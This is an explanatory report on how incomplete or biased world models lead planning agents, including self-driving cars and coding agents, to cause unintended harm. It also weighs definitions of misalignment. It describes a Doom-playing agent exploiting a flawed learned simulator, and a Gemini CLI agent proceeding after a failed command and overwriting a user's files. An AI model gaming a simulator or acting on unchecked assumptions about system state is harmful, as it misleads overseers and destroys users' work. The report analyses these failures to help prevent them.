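# Incomplete and Biased World Models as a Source of AI Misalignment

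## Planning agents, world models and the two kinds of gap

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to complete a task. Some agents plan before acting. They predict what each available action would lead to, rate the predicted outcomes, and take the action whose outcome is rated best. The predictions come from the agent's *world model*, its internal means of predicting how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. The *planner* is the part of the agent that compares the possible actions by their predicted outcomes and picks the best-rated one.

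A planning agent can cause harm without aiming to. Its world model may lack a *causal link*, a dependence by which changing one thing changes another, so the predicted outcomes leave out the harm. Or the model may predict the harm, but the agent gives it no weight when rating outcomes. Both problems bear on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values, although researchers disagree about whether to call the first one "misalignment".

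### How a planning agent chooses

A state *s* describes the situation at one moment, such as what is in a room and where the agent stands in it. An action *a* is something the agent can do in that state. The transition model P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. The utility U(s′) is a number that expresses how good the resulting state is, with the cost of the action already subtracted. To rate an action, the planner multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility:

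EU(a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × U(s′), where the sum runs over all possible next states s′.

The planner then picks the action with the highest expected utility, EU(a). Suppose one action has a 90% chance of a result worth 10 and a 10% chance of a result worth −20. Its expected utility is 9 − 2 = 7, so the planner picks it over a safe action worth 6.

Most real tasks take more than one step, and most agents cannot see the whole state. Zhu (2026) describes the general case in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the state, and chooses an action based on everything it has observed and done so far. It also receives a reward, a number that measures progress on its task, and aims to maximize the expected total reward over the whole run. Engineers often handle multi-step tasks with model predictive control,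 in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the new situation. Replanning corrects many prediction errors, provided they show up in what the agent observes.

The one-step formula shows where unintended harm can enter. P is supposed to describe the world, and U to express what matters in it, but the planner uses the agent's own P and U, which may do neither correctly. An outcome affects the choice only through the product of its probability and its utility. A harmful outcome therefore drops out of the sum if the agent's world model gives it a probability of zero, however bad it is, or if U gives it a utility of zero, however likely it is.

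### What counts as a world model

Researchers have not settled on a definition of "world model". *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the term has a fairly precise meaning in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards and uses a model to plan. There it usually refers to a learned transition model together with a reward predictor. Elsewhere, people also apply it to video generators that produce realistic footage but do not represent actions. The survey recommends distinguishing more clearly between predictive world models, which forecast future states given an action, and generative simulators, which produce realistic sensory data but need not support decisions. Zhu's own definition is broad and includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making.

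A world model matters for unintended harm because it predicts what the agent's own actions will do. A video generator that cannot take an action as input cannot be used to rate plans, so it is not a world model in the sense used here. *OpenWorldLib* (2026), which accompanies a shared codebase for world-model research, gives the usual formal definition as three probability distributions: one for the next state, one for what the agent observes, and one for the reward it receives. Including the reward is convenient for engineering, but it combines what will happen with how much it counts, and an agent can get either one wrong without the other. The rest of this report therefore treats the rating of outcomes as separate from the world model.

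World models in this sense range from explicit to implicit. A simulator is an explicit one, a program with a map of the building and rules for how air and objects move, and an engineer can open it and look for an air duct. "Model-free" agents learn directly from experience which actions work and have no separate component for prediction, but they can still contain an implicit world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that comes within a fixed margin of the best possible performance on a diverse enough set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof includes an algorithm that recovers an approximate transition model from the agent's choices, and the approximation improves as the agent performs better or masters more complex goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*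 (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random, though the model recovered from a randomised agent is less accurate. It also lowers the degree of generality that the proof requires, but some breadth is still necessary, so an agent that has only ever cleared insects out of one room may well have no representation of what lies behind the wall.

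Large language models fall somewhere in between. They learn by predicting the next word in text that describes events, actions and consequences. Zhu points out that this objective can therefore teach a model to choose an action in one context and to predict an action's effects in another. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), which proposes criteria for evaluating agents built around language models, describes the components of such an agent's world model as scattered across the language model's weights, the prompts, the tools, the databases where the agent stores notes, and the code that runs it. This makes them hard to inspect and update. Some designs make the predictions explicit. SimuRA, one of the systems the paper discusses, uses a language model to simulate each candidate action before acting.

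Few language-model agents explicitly compute expected utility, so the planning formula is an idealisation for them. It still separates two questions we can ask about any agent after an accident: did the agent predict the harm, and did the harm affect its choice?

### The storeroom example

An agent has to clear insects from a storeroom, using either spray or traps. Spray has a benefit of 10 and a cost of 1, for a net value of 9. Traps have a benefit of 8 and a cost of 3, for a net value of 5. An air duct connects the storeroom to a room where someone is asleep, and spraying has a 20% chance of harming them. The harm would subtract 100 on the same scale, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20. Spraying is therefore worth 9 − 20 = −11, and the agent should set traps.

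Three agents with the same task and the same planner can rate the options as follows.

| Agent | Rating of spray | Rating of traps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows of the duct and gives the sleeper full weight | 9 − (0.2 × 100) = −11 | 5 | Traps |
| Does not know of the duct | 9 − (0 × 100) = 9 | 5 | Spray |
| Knows of the duct but gives the sleeper no weight | 9 − (0.2 × 0) = 9 | 5 | Spray |

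The agent that does not know about the duct has a *causal gap*: its world model omits a causal link that exists in the world, or gets it wrong. This agent would have cared about the sleeper if its calculation had included the sleeper. A link can be wrong because of confounding, for instance, where the agent mistakes two effects of a common cause for cause and effect. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of the risks of learned world models, explains that an inaccurate predicted future can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

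The agent that knows about the duct and sprays anyway has a *moral gap*, which is an outcome that matters morally but gets too little or no weight when the agent rates its plans. An outcome's *moral weight* is how much it counts in that rating for the sake of someone it affects. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) uses the term "moral breadth" for the scope of entities that an agent treats as morally relevant. In those terms, the sleeper is outside this agent's moral breadth. Moral philosophers disagree about how anyone could establish the correct weights, but the example depends only on the premise that a sleeping person's health counts for something.

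A partial gap of either kind is enough to make the agent spray. Before counting the harm, the agent rates spray only 4 points above traps, so it sprays whenever it puts the expected harm below 4. An agent that counts the harm to the sleeper at its full value of 100 but estimates the risk at 3% instead of 20% rates spray at 9 − 3 = 6 and uses it. An agent that has the risk right but counts the harm as 15 also sprays, because 0.2 × 15 is also 3.

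An observer who sees only the spraying cannot tell the two faulty agents apart, because they arrive at the same rating of 9. They come apart when someone shows them the building plan. The agent with the causal gap adds the duct to its world model, revises its rating to −11 and sets traps. The agent with the moral gap learns nothing new and sprays. An agent may also have both gaps, in which case it too goes on spraying after seeing the plan, and only then does the second fault become visible. (All this assumes that the agent takes in the correction. Whether an agent would find the duct by its own experience is another matter, and depends partly on whether it ever considers the possibility of a duct.)

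Deliberate harm is different from both. An agent harms the sleeper deliberately if the harm itself raises its rating of the plan, either as a goal or as a means to one. Sealing the duct would test for this. The two faulty agents would still rate spray at 9 and use it as before, but an agent that wanted the sleeper harmed would rate spray lower and look for another way into the room. For the faulty agents the harm is a *side effect*, a change the agent causes that is not part of its task. This does not make the two agents morally equivalent. A person who knew about the duct and sprayed anyway could hardly excuse it by saying the poisoning was not part of the plan.

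The operator's intent is a separate matter. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to their owners, defines unintentional harm as harmful behaviour by an agent whose operator does not seek the harmful outcome. One example is a customer-retention agent told to reduce cancellations, which finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. The definition suits attribution, where the aim is to establish who deployed the agent and why. It does not distinguish between the agents in the storeroom, because in every case the operator wanted only to get rid of the insects.

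### Whether such harm is misalignment

Under one influential definition, only the second faulty agent would count as misaligned. The definition comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind that sorts the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the countermeasures they call for. AGI here means AI with broad abilities at or above the level of skilled humans. The paper defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the intent of its developer. If the system did not know that its outputs would lead to the harm, the paper classes the case as a mistake. Its example is an agent that runs a power grid, is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns the line out by overloading it.

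"Knowing" is meant very broadly here. Shah and colleagues call behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, and which must therefore be present in the system or in its training process. A factor counts if researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads information off the model's internal activity, to detect it, even if the system cannot put it into words. A loan-screening system can be misaligned in this sense if some part of it marks applicants down for belonging to a minority, even though nothing in it resembles a conscious policy.

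Extrinsic reasons lie in the outside world. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that makes a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral. The joke is a mistake because nobody has told the system about the funeral, which is what makes the joke harmful. They say much the same of a system that designs a new compound without knowing that it has destructive properties, like the fictional "ice-nine" in a Kurt Vonnegut novel.

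They draw the line between misalignment and mistakes here because the two call for different remedies. Against misalignment they propose informed oversight, in which an overseer comes to know everything that the system "knew" when it produced an output, and can then object. For example, an overseer could ask for the main side effects of a plan, but this doesn't help if the system is unaware of them. For mistakes they recommend more capable systems, along with checks on actions before they take effect, cautious deployment in stages, and keeping AI out of situations where a few wrong moves could be catastrophic. They think mistakes are much less likely than misalignment or misuse to cause severe harm, outside areas such as novel scientific research and military use, and leave them out of their scope. But by severe harm they mean harm on a scale that matters to humanity as a whole, so their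 judgement gives no reason to neglect the mistakes of an agent whose errors would hurt one person.

In the storeroom example, the distinction between mistakes and misalignment roughly matches the two gaps. The agent that does not know of the duct makes a mistake, much like the joke at the funeral. The agent that knows of it and gives the sleeper no weight is misaligned, assuming that its developers would object. The match is inexact because the sense of "knowing" is so broad. Suppose the agent's training data included the building plan, and a probe could find the duct in the model's internal activity, but the planner never used it. The agent's planning then has a causal gap, but the reason for the harm is arguably intrinsic. Shah and colleagues also list incorrect training data among the intrinsic reasons, so a causal gap that comes from skewed data might count as misalignment too. However,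 they class an AI system's recommendation of glue to keep the cheese on a pizza as a mistake. The system had mistaken sarcasm in the text it drew on for serious advice, so it lacked skill more than information.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their "misalignment" covers only part of what the alignment literature discusses. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three uses of the word. In the first, a system is aligned if it reliably does what people want, so any shortfall is misalignment and both faulty agents are misaligned. In the second, misalignment means creating or worsening undesirable trends in society, which faults in a single storeroom are unlikely to do. The third comes from worries about AI taking control from humans and reserves the word for systems that optimise for undesirable effects. On a strict reading,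 this excludes both faulty agents, because neither is steering towards the harm. Jha and colleagues also distinguish harms caused by incompetence, which fit the causal gap, from harms caused by misdirected competence, which are closer to the moral gap.

Working definitions of misalignment are looser. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) introduces a scheme for disclosing instances of misalignment, together with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior". Experimenters need stricter definitions when they sort individual cases. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which tests computer-operating agents, uses an agent's written reasoning to check whether the harmful behaviour was an intended goal. If the agent slipped up while pursuing a harmless goal, the case counts as a general mistake, which better capabilities should fix. An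 agent with a moral gap fits neither description, because it has a harmless goal and does not plan towards the harm, yet no improvement in its predictions would stop it from spraying.

A serious objection to using the word "misalignment" broadly is that a harmful outcome cannot by itself show that a system was misaligned, as Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Intentions are not directly observable, and almost anyone can describe a bad result as unintended after the event, so misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. Großmann compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time, and would judge alignment against a target that people fixed in advance. Even then, judging by consequences requires an accurate picture of the world. In Großmann's example, an AI system helps a pharmaceutical company optimise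 a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. A new pathogen then emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same capability could be used to do harm.

The following definition answers the objection and keeps the wide sense. An agent's behaviour is misaligned if it goes against what its users or developers already intended before it acted, whether or not the agent foresaw the result. Both faulty agents meet this condition. Whoever sent them to the storeroom already wanted nobody to be poisoned before the spraying, and anyone with the building plan could have seen the duct. If nobody could have known of the danger at the time, as with a pathogen that did not yet exist, the harm is an accident. "Mistake", in Google DeepMind's sense, refers to cases where the agent did not know, in that broad sense of "knowing", that its outputs would lead to the harm.

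## How a missing or wrong causal link leads to harm

The storeroom agent sprayed because its world model contained no air duct. Causal gaps can also arise in other ways, and the right fix depends on the kind of gap. For example, a software agent might run the boiler in a small block of flats. The boiler gives off carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas with no smell, which escapes through a motorised vent. Closing the vent saves heat. The agent's task is to keep the flats warm at low cost, and it gives the residents' safety full weight, but a causal gap can still lead it to poison them in at least five ways.

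### Five forms of causal gap

The agent's model may leave out a variable. If it tracks temperature, fuel and the position of the vent but not carbon monoxide, closing the vent appears to save fuel with no downside, because the agent cannot predict that a resident would be poisoned.

The model may also contain the variable but lack the causal link. Suppose a detector in the hallway sends carbon monoxide readings to the agent, but the model treats them as unrelated to the vent. The agent then predicts the same reading whether the vent is open or closed, and closes the vent.

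The agent may also mistake a correlation for a cause. Suppose the caretaker has always opened the boiler-room window on days when the boiler ran at full power. The agent's records show little carbon monoxide on those days, so it predicts that full power is safe. It then runs the boiler at full power overnight while the caretaker is away and the window is shut.

An agent can understand perfectly how a boiler works and still be wrong about what state it is in now. For example, the agent sends a command to open the vent, the motor jams, and the agent continues as if the vent were open.

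Finally, the harm may fall beyond the *planning horizon*, the number of steps the planner looks ahead. A planner with a horizon of H steps adds up only the predicted rewards r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H. If the agent plans one hour ahead and the gas takes three hours to reach a dangerous level, the agent counts the heat saved by closing the vent but not the danger. Replanning may prevent the harm in this case, because after two hours the danger comes within the horizon and the agent can reopen the vent. Replanning would not help if the agent's first step had started an irreversible process.

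The jammed vent and the short horizon fit the definition of a causal gap only loosely. With the jammed vent, every link in the model may be right, but the agent gives its transition model P(s′ | s, a) the wrong state s. With the short horizon, the model may contain the link, but the planner stops before reaching it. Both belong here because, as with a missing link, the prediction used to choose the plan leaves out an effect of the action.

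### Observation and intervention

A correlation mistaken for a causal link is harder to spot than the other forms, because the agent's predictions can match its records perfectly and still fail when the agent sets a variable instead of observing it. A low barometer reading is good evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. P(y | x) is the probability of y in cases where we observe x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone intervenes to set x. P(storm | low reading) is high, but P(storm | do(low reading)) is the ordinary chance of a storm.

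*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) sets out the standard formal model of cause and effect, the structural causal model, in which each variable's value is a function of its direct causes and a random noise term. In the barometer example, air pressure directly causes both the reading and the storm. The operation do(X = x) replaces the function that normally determines X with the fixed value x and leaves every other function unchanged. Pushing the needle therefore stops the reading from depending on air pressure but doesn't change the weather.

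A planner chooses its own actions, so it needs P(s′ | s, do(a)), but it learns P(s′ | s, a) from records. These are equal if the recorded actions were chosen at random or for reasons that the state s fully captures. They can differ if something missing from s influenced both the choice of action and the outcome.

Zou (2026) writes in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that current world models learn correlations well but seldom represent causal dependencies explicitly. Zou's example is a driving model that has learned to associate poor visibility with collisions. But to show that a car is safe, engineers need to know how the risk changes when visibility itself deteriorates. Human drivers tend to slow down in fog, for instance, so their collision rate in fog would understate the danger to a car that did not slow down.

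### The pneumonia study

The best-known case of this error comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount, neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (The score measures how well a model ranks patients by risk: 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.)

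The researchers also tried a less accurate system that produced readable rules. It learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was very effective. Asthmatics also tend to seek treatment sooner (Caruana, 2017, lecture slides). Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than average.

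The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they could not read what else the networks had learned. They judged the networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead, so the error harmed nobody. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on 14,199 of the patients' records, and the asthma pattern appeared again. The records described each patient by 46 features, such as age, heart rate and chest X-ray findings, but did not include the care the patient went on to receive.

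A standard accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the patients in the training data, so rating asthmatics as low-risk improved a model's score.

A planner using such a model could kill people. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with both asthma and pneumonia, 900 are severely ill and 100 mildly ill. Doctors send every severe case to intensive care, where 6% die, and every mild case home, where 1% die. If the severe cases were sent home instead, 30% would die.

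| Illness | Patients | Care in the records | Deaths in the records | Deaths if everyone goes home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 900 | Intensive care | 54 | 270 |
| Mild | 100 | Home | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 55 | 271 |

In these records, P(death | asthma) is 55/1,000, or 5.5%. Suppose the death rate for other pneumonia patients is 11%, and the planner sends home anyone with a predicted risk below 8%. It then sends all the asthmatics home, and 271 of the next 1,000 die instead of 55, an increase of 216. This can happen even if the planner gives every death full weight, because it predicted only 55.

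Adding each patient's care to the records would not be enough to fix this, and could make it worse. Among the asthmatics, 1% of those who went home died, against 6% of those in intensive care. A planner that took this for the effect of the care would conclude that intensive care makes death six times as likely. The difference comes from severity, which decided where the doctors sent each patient and also affected who died. Writing z for severity, and leaving out the condition that all these patients have asthma:

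P(death | home) = Σ P(death | home, z) × P(z | home) = 1%

P(death | do(home)) = Σ P(death | home, z) × P(z) = (0.9 × 30%) + (0.1 × 1%) = 27.1%

The first sum weights each level of severity by its share of the patients who actually went home, all of whom were mild cases. The second weights it by its share of all the patients, because the planner is about to send everyone home. (The second formula is correct only if severity is the only thing that influenced both the care and the deaths.)

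To calculate the second sum, a hospital must record severity and know the 30% figure for severe cases sent home. Its records don't contain that figure because no severe case ever went home. The hospital could estimate it by sending some severe cases home at random, but Caruana and colleagues point out that altering or randomising patients' care to get better data is usually unethical, so researchers have to learn from the data they have.

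Caruana and colleagues propose a new model that doctors can read and correct. Someone who notices the asthma term can delete it or change its sign, much as the researchers in the 1990s could with logistic regression. But they must first find the pattern suspicious. The new model also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier or more aggressive care again explains this. They give pregnancy as a hypothetical example of a pattern that a neural network might have learned in the same way without anyone noticing.

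Even the correct P(y | do(x)) is not enough to determine whether an action harms particular people. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. A planner that compares survival rates would rate them equally. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it, while the first treatment kills no one. To distinguish the two, an agent needs a causal model detailed enough to predict what would have happened to the same patient without treatment.

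### Two car crashes and a lost folder

In real accidents, the causal gap is usually one of several failures. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the car's predictions second by second. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, while travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h).

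The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of that kind of object, such as following the lane for a vehicle. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". So the software lacked the link between a person being on the road away from a crosswalk and that person crossing the road.

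The software could still have predicted the crossing from the woman's movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and with each switch it discarded her earlier positions. The planner was therefore also working from false information about the present. The woman was walking steadily towards the car's path, but until the last second and a half the software predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

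The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph. Uber's engineers had designed it to hold back the brakes for one second in an emergency, because they worried that the car would manoeuvre violently in response to false alarms.

The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road but was distracted by her phone. The NTSB named this human failure as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired. The Volvo's built-in emergency braking was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, it would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

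Uber later changed the software so that its predictions could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. When Uber simulated the crash with a newer version, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit the pedestrian. This supports the NTSB's account, but it cannot show how much the missing goal mattered by itself, because Uber had changed several things at once.

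The second crash happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Koopman (2024) reconstructed these events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from reports that Cruise had commissioned, including a technical investigation by the engineering firm Exponent.

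The most important error here concerned the present state. Exponent determined that the taxi had classified the collision as a side impact and pulled over as a result, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Pulling over after a side impact gets a car out of traffic and normally endangers nobody. It was harmful in this case because a person was under the car and the software had not registered that she was there.

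A causal link was also missing earlier. Nearly five seconds before the taxi hit the pedestrian, it had predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with the two colliding. It did not account for that possibility, so it could not predict that she might end up in the taxi's lane.

Citing Exponent's review, Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the taxi also failed to identify that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. It started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before Cruise's remote staff could assess the scene. Koopman argues that the taxi had enough recent information to suggest it had hit a pedestrian and lost track of her, and that it should have needed the remote staff's permission to move. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The taxi stopped early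 only because it detected a slipping wheel. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

In July 2025, a coding agent made a simpler mistake about the current state of a user's computer. Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on the user's computer. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* describes him as a product manager, not a developer. He asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the agent could not rename the folder it was working in, so it proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded.

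Gemini CLI tried to move a user's files into a new folder that it wrongly believed existed. The moves overwrote all but one of the files, according to the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*. This could happen if each move renamed the file to the missing folder's name, so that every file replaced the one before. The files were lost also because the commands overwrote them without keeping a copy and the agent did not check that the folder existed before using it.

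The account comes from Gupta, and its technical details are less certain than the loss itself. A copy of an online discussion on frontpage quotes his warning that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the analysis with AI's help. It also quotes the agent's explanation that the command "likely failed silently". That explanation is weak evidence of why the agent missed the failure, because a language model that explains its mistake afterwards may just be producing a plausible reading of the log.

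Fortune (2026) reported a similar confusion that did far more harm to another user. Because of a mistake in setting up a laptop, the automation was wrong about which systems were real, and it erased a production system. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can require it to ask before taking certain actions, but Fortune notes that some prefer to let it run by itself, partly to save time.

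### What would reveal each gap

If the model lacks only a link, more data of the kind the agent already collects can be enough. The agent can learn from a log of vent positions and carbon monoxide readings that the two are correlated, provided the vent has sometimes been closed and the model can represent the connection. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but more driving would not have helped unless someone also changed the software's design, which included no goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks.

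An agent whose model is missing a variable gains little from more of the same measurements. The boiler agent needs a carbon monoxide detector, or someone to tell it about the gas. Its existing data could at most provide a hint, such as residents falling ill for no reason it can identify.

More of the same data can make a mistaken correlation worse, because the agent becomes more confident in the pattern. An experiment would expose the error. The agent could run the boiler at full power for short periods with the window shut while someone watches the detector, and a hospital could in principle randomise care. Where that is too dangerous, people have to work out how the data was produced, as the researchers did when they traced the asthma rule to intensive care.

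Correcting a false belief about the current situation requires checking that situation, and better knowledge of how the world works can't replace the check. Gupta's agent could have listed the contents of the new folder before moving anything into it. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, so a short wait might have kept the taxi from dragging the pedestrian.

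Engineers can look for harm beyond the planning horizon by running the same plan through the same model for longer and checking whether the plan's rating changes. The boiler agent needs no new data for this if its model already describes how carbon monoxide builds up. However, the longer forecast takes more computation, and its accuracy depends on predictions several steps ahead, each of which builds on all the earlier ones.

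## Why planning magnifies errors in the model

Even a model that is accurate on average can lead a planner to choose a harmful plan. The planner carries out only the highest-rated plan, and a plan can rate highly because it is good or because the model errs in its favour. The chosen plan therefore tends to be one the model overrates.

### The optimizer's curse

When a decision maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is too high on average, even if the errors in each option's estimate average out to zero. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

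Suppose that n plans are all truly worth 0, and that the model's errors in valuing them are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If F(v) is the probability that one error is at most v, the probability that all n errors are at most v is F(v)ⁿ. We can calculate the average of the highest error from this formula.

| Plans compared | Average overrating of the chosen plan |
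|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The figures for up to ten plans come from Smith and Winkler, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces them. The last two rows apply the same formula to more plans. The overrating grows slowly with the number of plans, but planners often compare very many. An agent with ten possible actions at each of three steps has 1,000 plans to compare.

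The storeroom agent can harm the sleeper this way even if it knows about the duct and gives the sleeper full weight. Suppose it has 100 milder spray mixtures, each with a 6% chance of harming the sleeper. Each mixture is truly worth 9 − (0.06 × 100) = 3, so the agent should set traps, which it correctly rates at 5. But its estimates of the 100 risks have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest estimate is then about 3.5% on average, which gives that mixture a rating of 5.5, higher than the rating for traps.

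The agent sprays if any of its estimates falls below 4%. The probability that it sprays is 2% with one mixture, 21% with ten and 90% with 100. So giving the agent more mixtures makes it more likely to spray, even though the mixtures are all equally dangerous and its estimates are right on average.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is excessive optimism about the chosen option, which need not be a bad choice. If the agent had to use one of the 100 mixtures, picking the one with the lowest estimated risk would be sensible. The agent goes wrong because it compares the best of 100 uncertain ratings with one accurate rating. Any planner that has one familiar, safe option and many unfamiliar ones can make the same mistake.

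The effect does not depend on the errors being independent, as Ben-Haim shows in a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's true value. The chosen option is therefore overrated by at least as much as the best option, whose error averages zero.

The effect is smaller when the plans' errors are correlated. If every pair of errors among 100 plans has a correlation of 0.75, the average overrating halves, from 2.5 to 1.25. If all the errors are identical, the effect disappears, because they don't change how the plans rank. An error shared by only some of the plans can still cause harm. An agent that doesn't know about the duct overrates every mixture by the same 6 points and ranks them all above the traps.

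The effect also shrinks when the plans differ in true value. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1 and the same standard normal errors. The decision maker picked the best option 73% of the time and overrated the chosen option by 0.54 on average. With true values of −2, 0 and 2, these figures were 92% and 0.21. (The original paper gave the overrating as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.) But if very large errors are more common than the normal distribution implies, the overrating grows faster as the number of plans increases.

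Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior, a view of how good such options usually are. Suppose the agent expects mixtures to be worth 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Its errors have the same standard deviation, so it should move each rating halfway towards 3. The rating of 5.5 becomes 4.25, and the agent sets traps. If the prior is right, this removes the curse, but Ben-Haim points out that the agent has to get the prior from somewhere.

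Researchers often neglect the problem in their own work. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decision-making from the journal *Management Science*. All but two estimated the benefit of a decision rule from a fitted model, a method known to overstate the benefit for the same reason.

### Policies that exploit a learned simulator

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent can learn a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by practising in a learned simulator instead of the real environment. Training searches through a huge number of policies and can find one that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. Researchers call this *model exploitation*.

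The classic example comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *World Models*. They used 10,000 runs of random play to train a simulator of a scene from the video game *Doom* in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. An agent played in this simulator, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that made fireballs vanish as they formed, which is impossible in the real game.

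Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how random the simulator's predictions were. At the lowest setting, the agent scored 2,086 in the simulator but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than the 210 from random play. The simulated monsters never fired at that setting, whatever the agent did, so the search for flaws does not explain the gap. At a higher setting, flaws were harder to exploit, and the agent scored 918 in the simulator and 1,092 in the real game. Adding still more randomness made the simulator too difficult to learn from, and the real score fell to 753.

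The same weakness affects current robot simulators, which predict video of what a robot's actions will do. *WoVR* (2026) shows one predicting a successful grasp where the real robot fails. *VLAW* (2026) attributes such errors partly to training data that consists mostly of successful demonstrations, which makes the simulators too optimistic. Their errors then no longer average zero, and choosing the best-rated policy adds to this existing bias.

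Planning also magnifies errors because training changes where the robot goes. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only the changed policy visits. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy drops on unfamiliar actions. They tested six models trained on expert demonstrations on 1,750 action sequences across 50 tasks, and compared each predicted video with the result of running the same actions in a conventional physics simulator.

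All six models did worse on actions that differed from the experts'. The error in the predicted path of the robot's hand rose by 0.010 to 0.035 metres, and the share of visibly broken videos rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Some videos looked realistic but showed the robot doing something other than what it was told. Training on a wider range of actions reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. These tests show that the conditions for exploitation exist, but they don't show a policy exploiting them. Practice in flawed simulators can still help, and Chen and colleagues suggest that robots may benefit simply from seeing more varied images.

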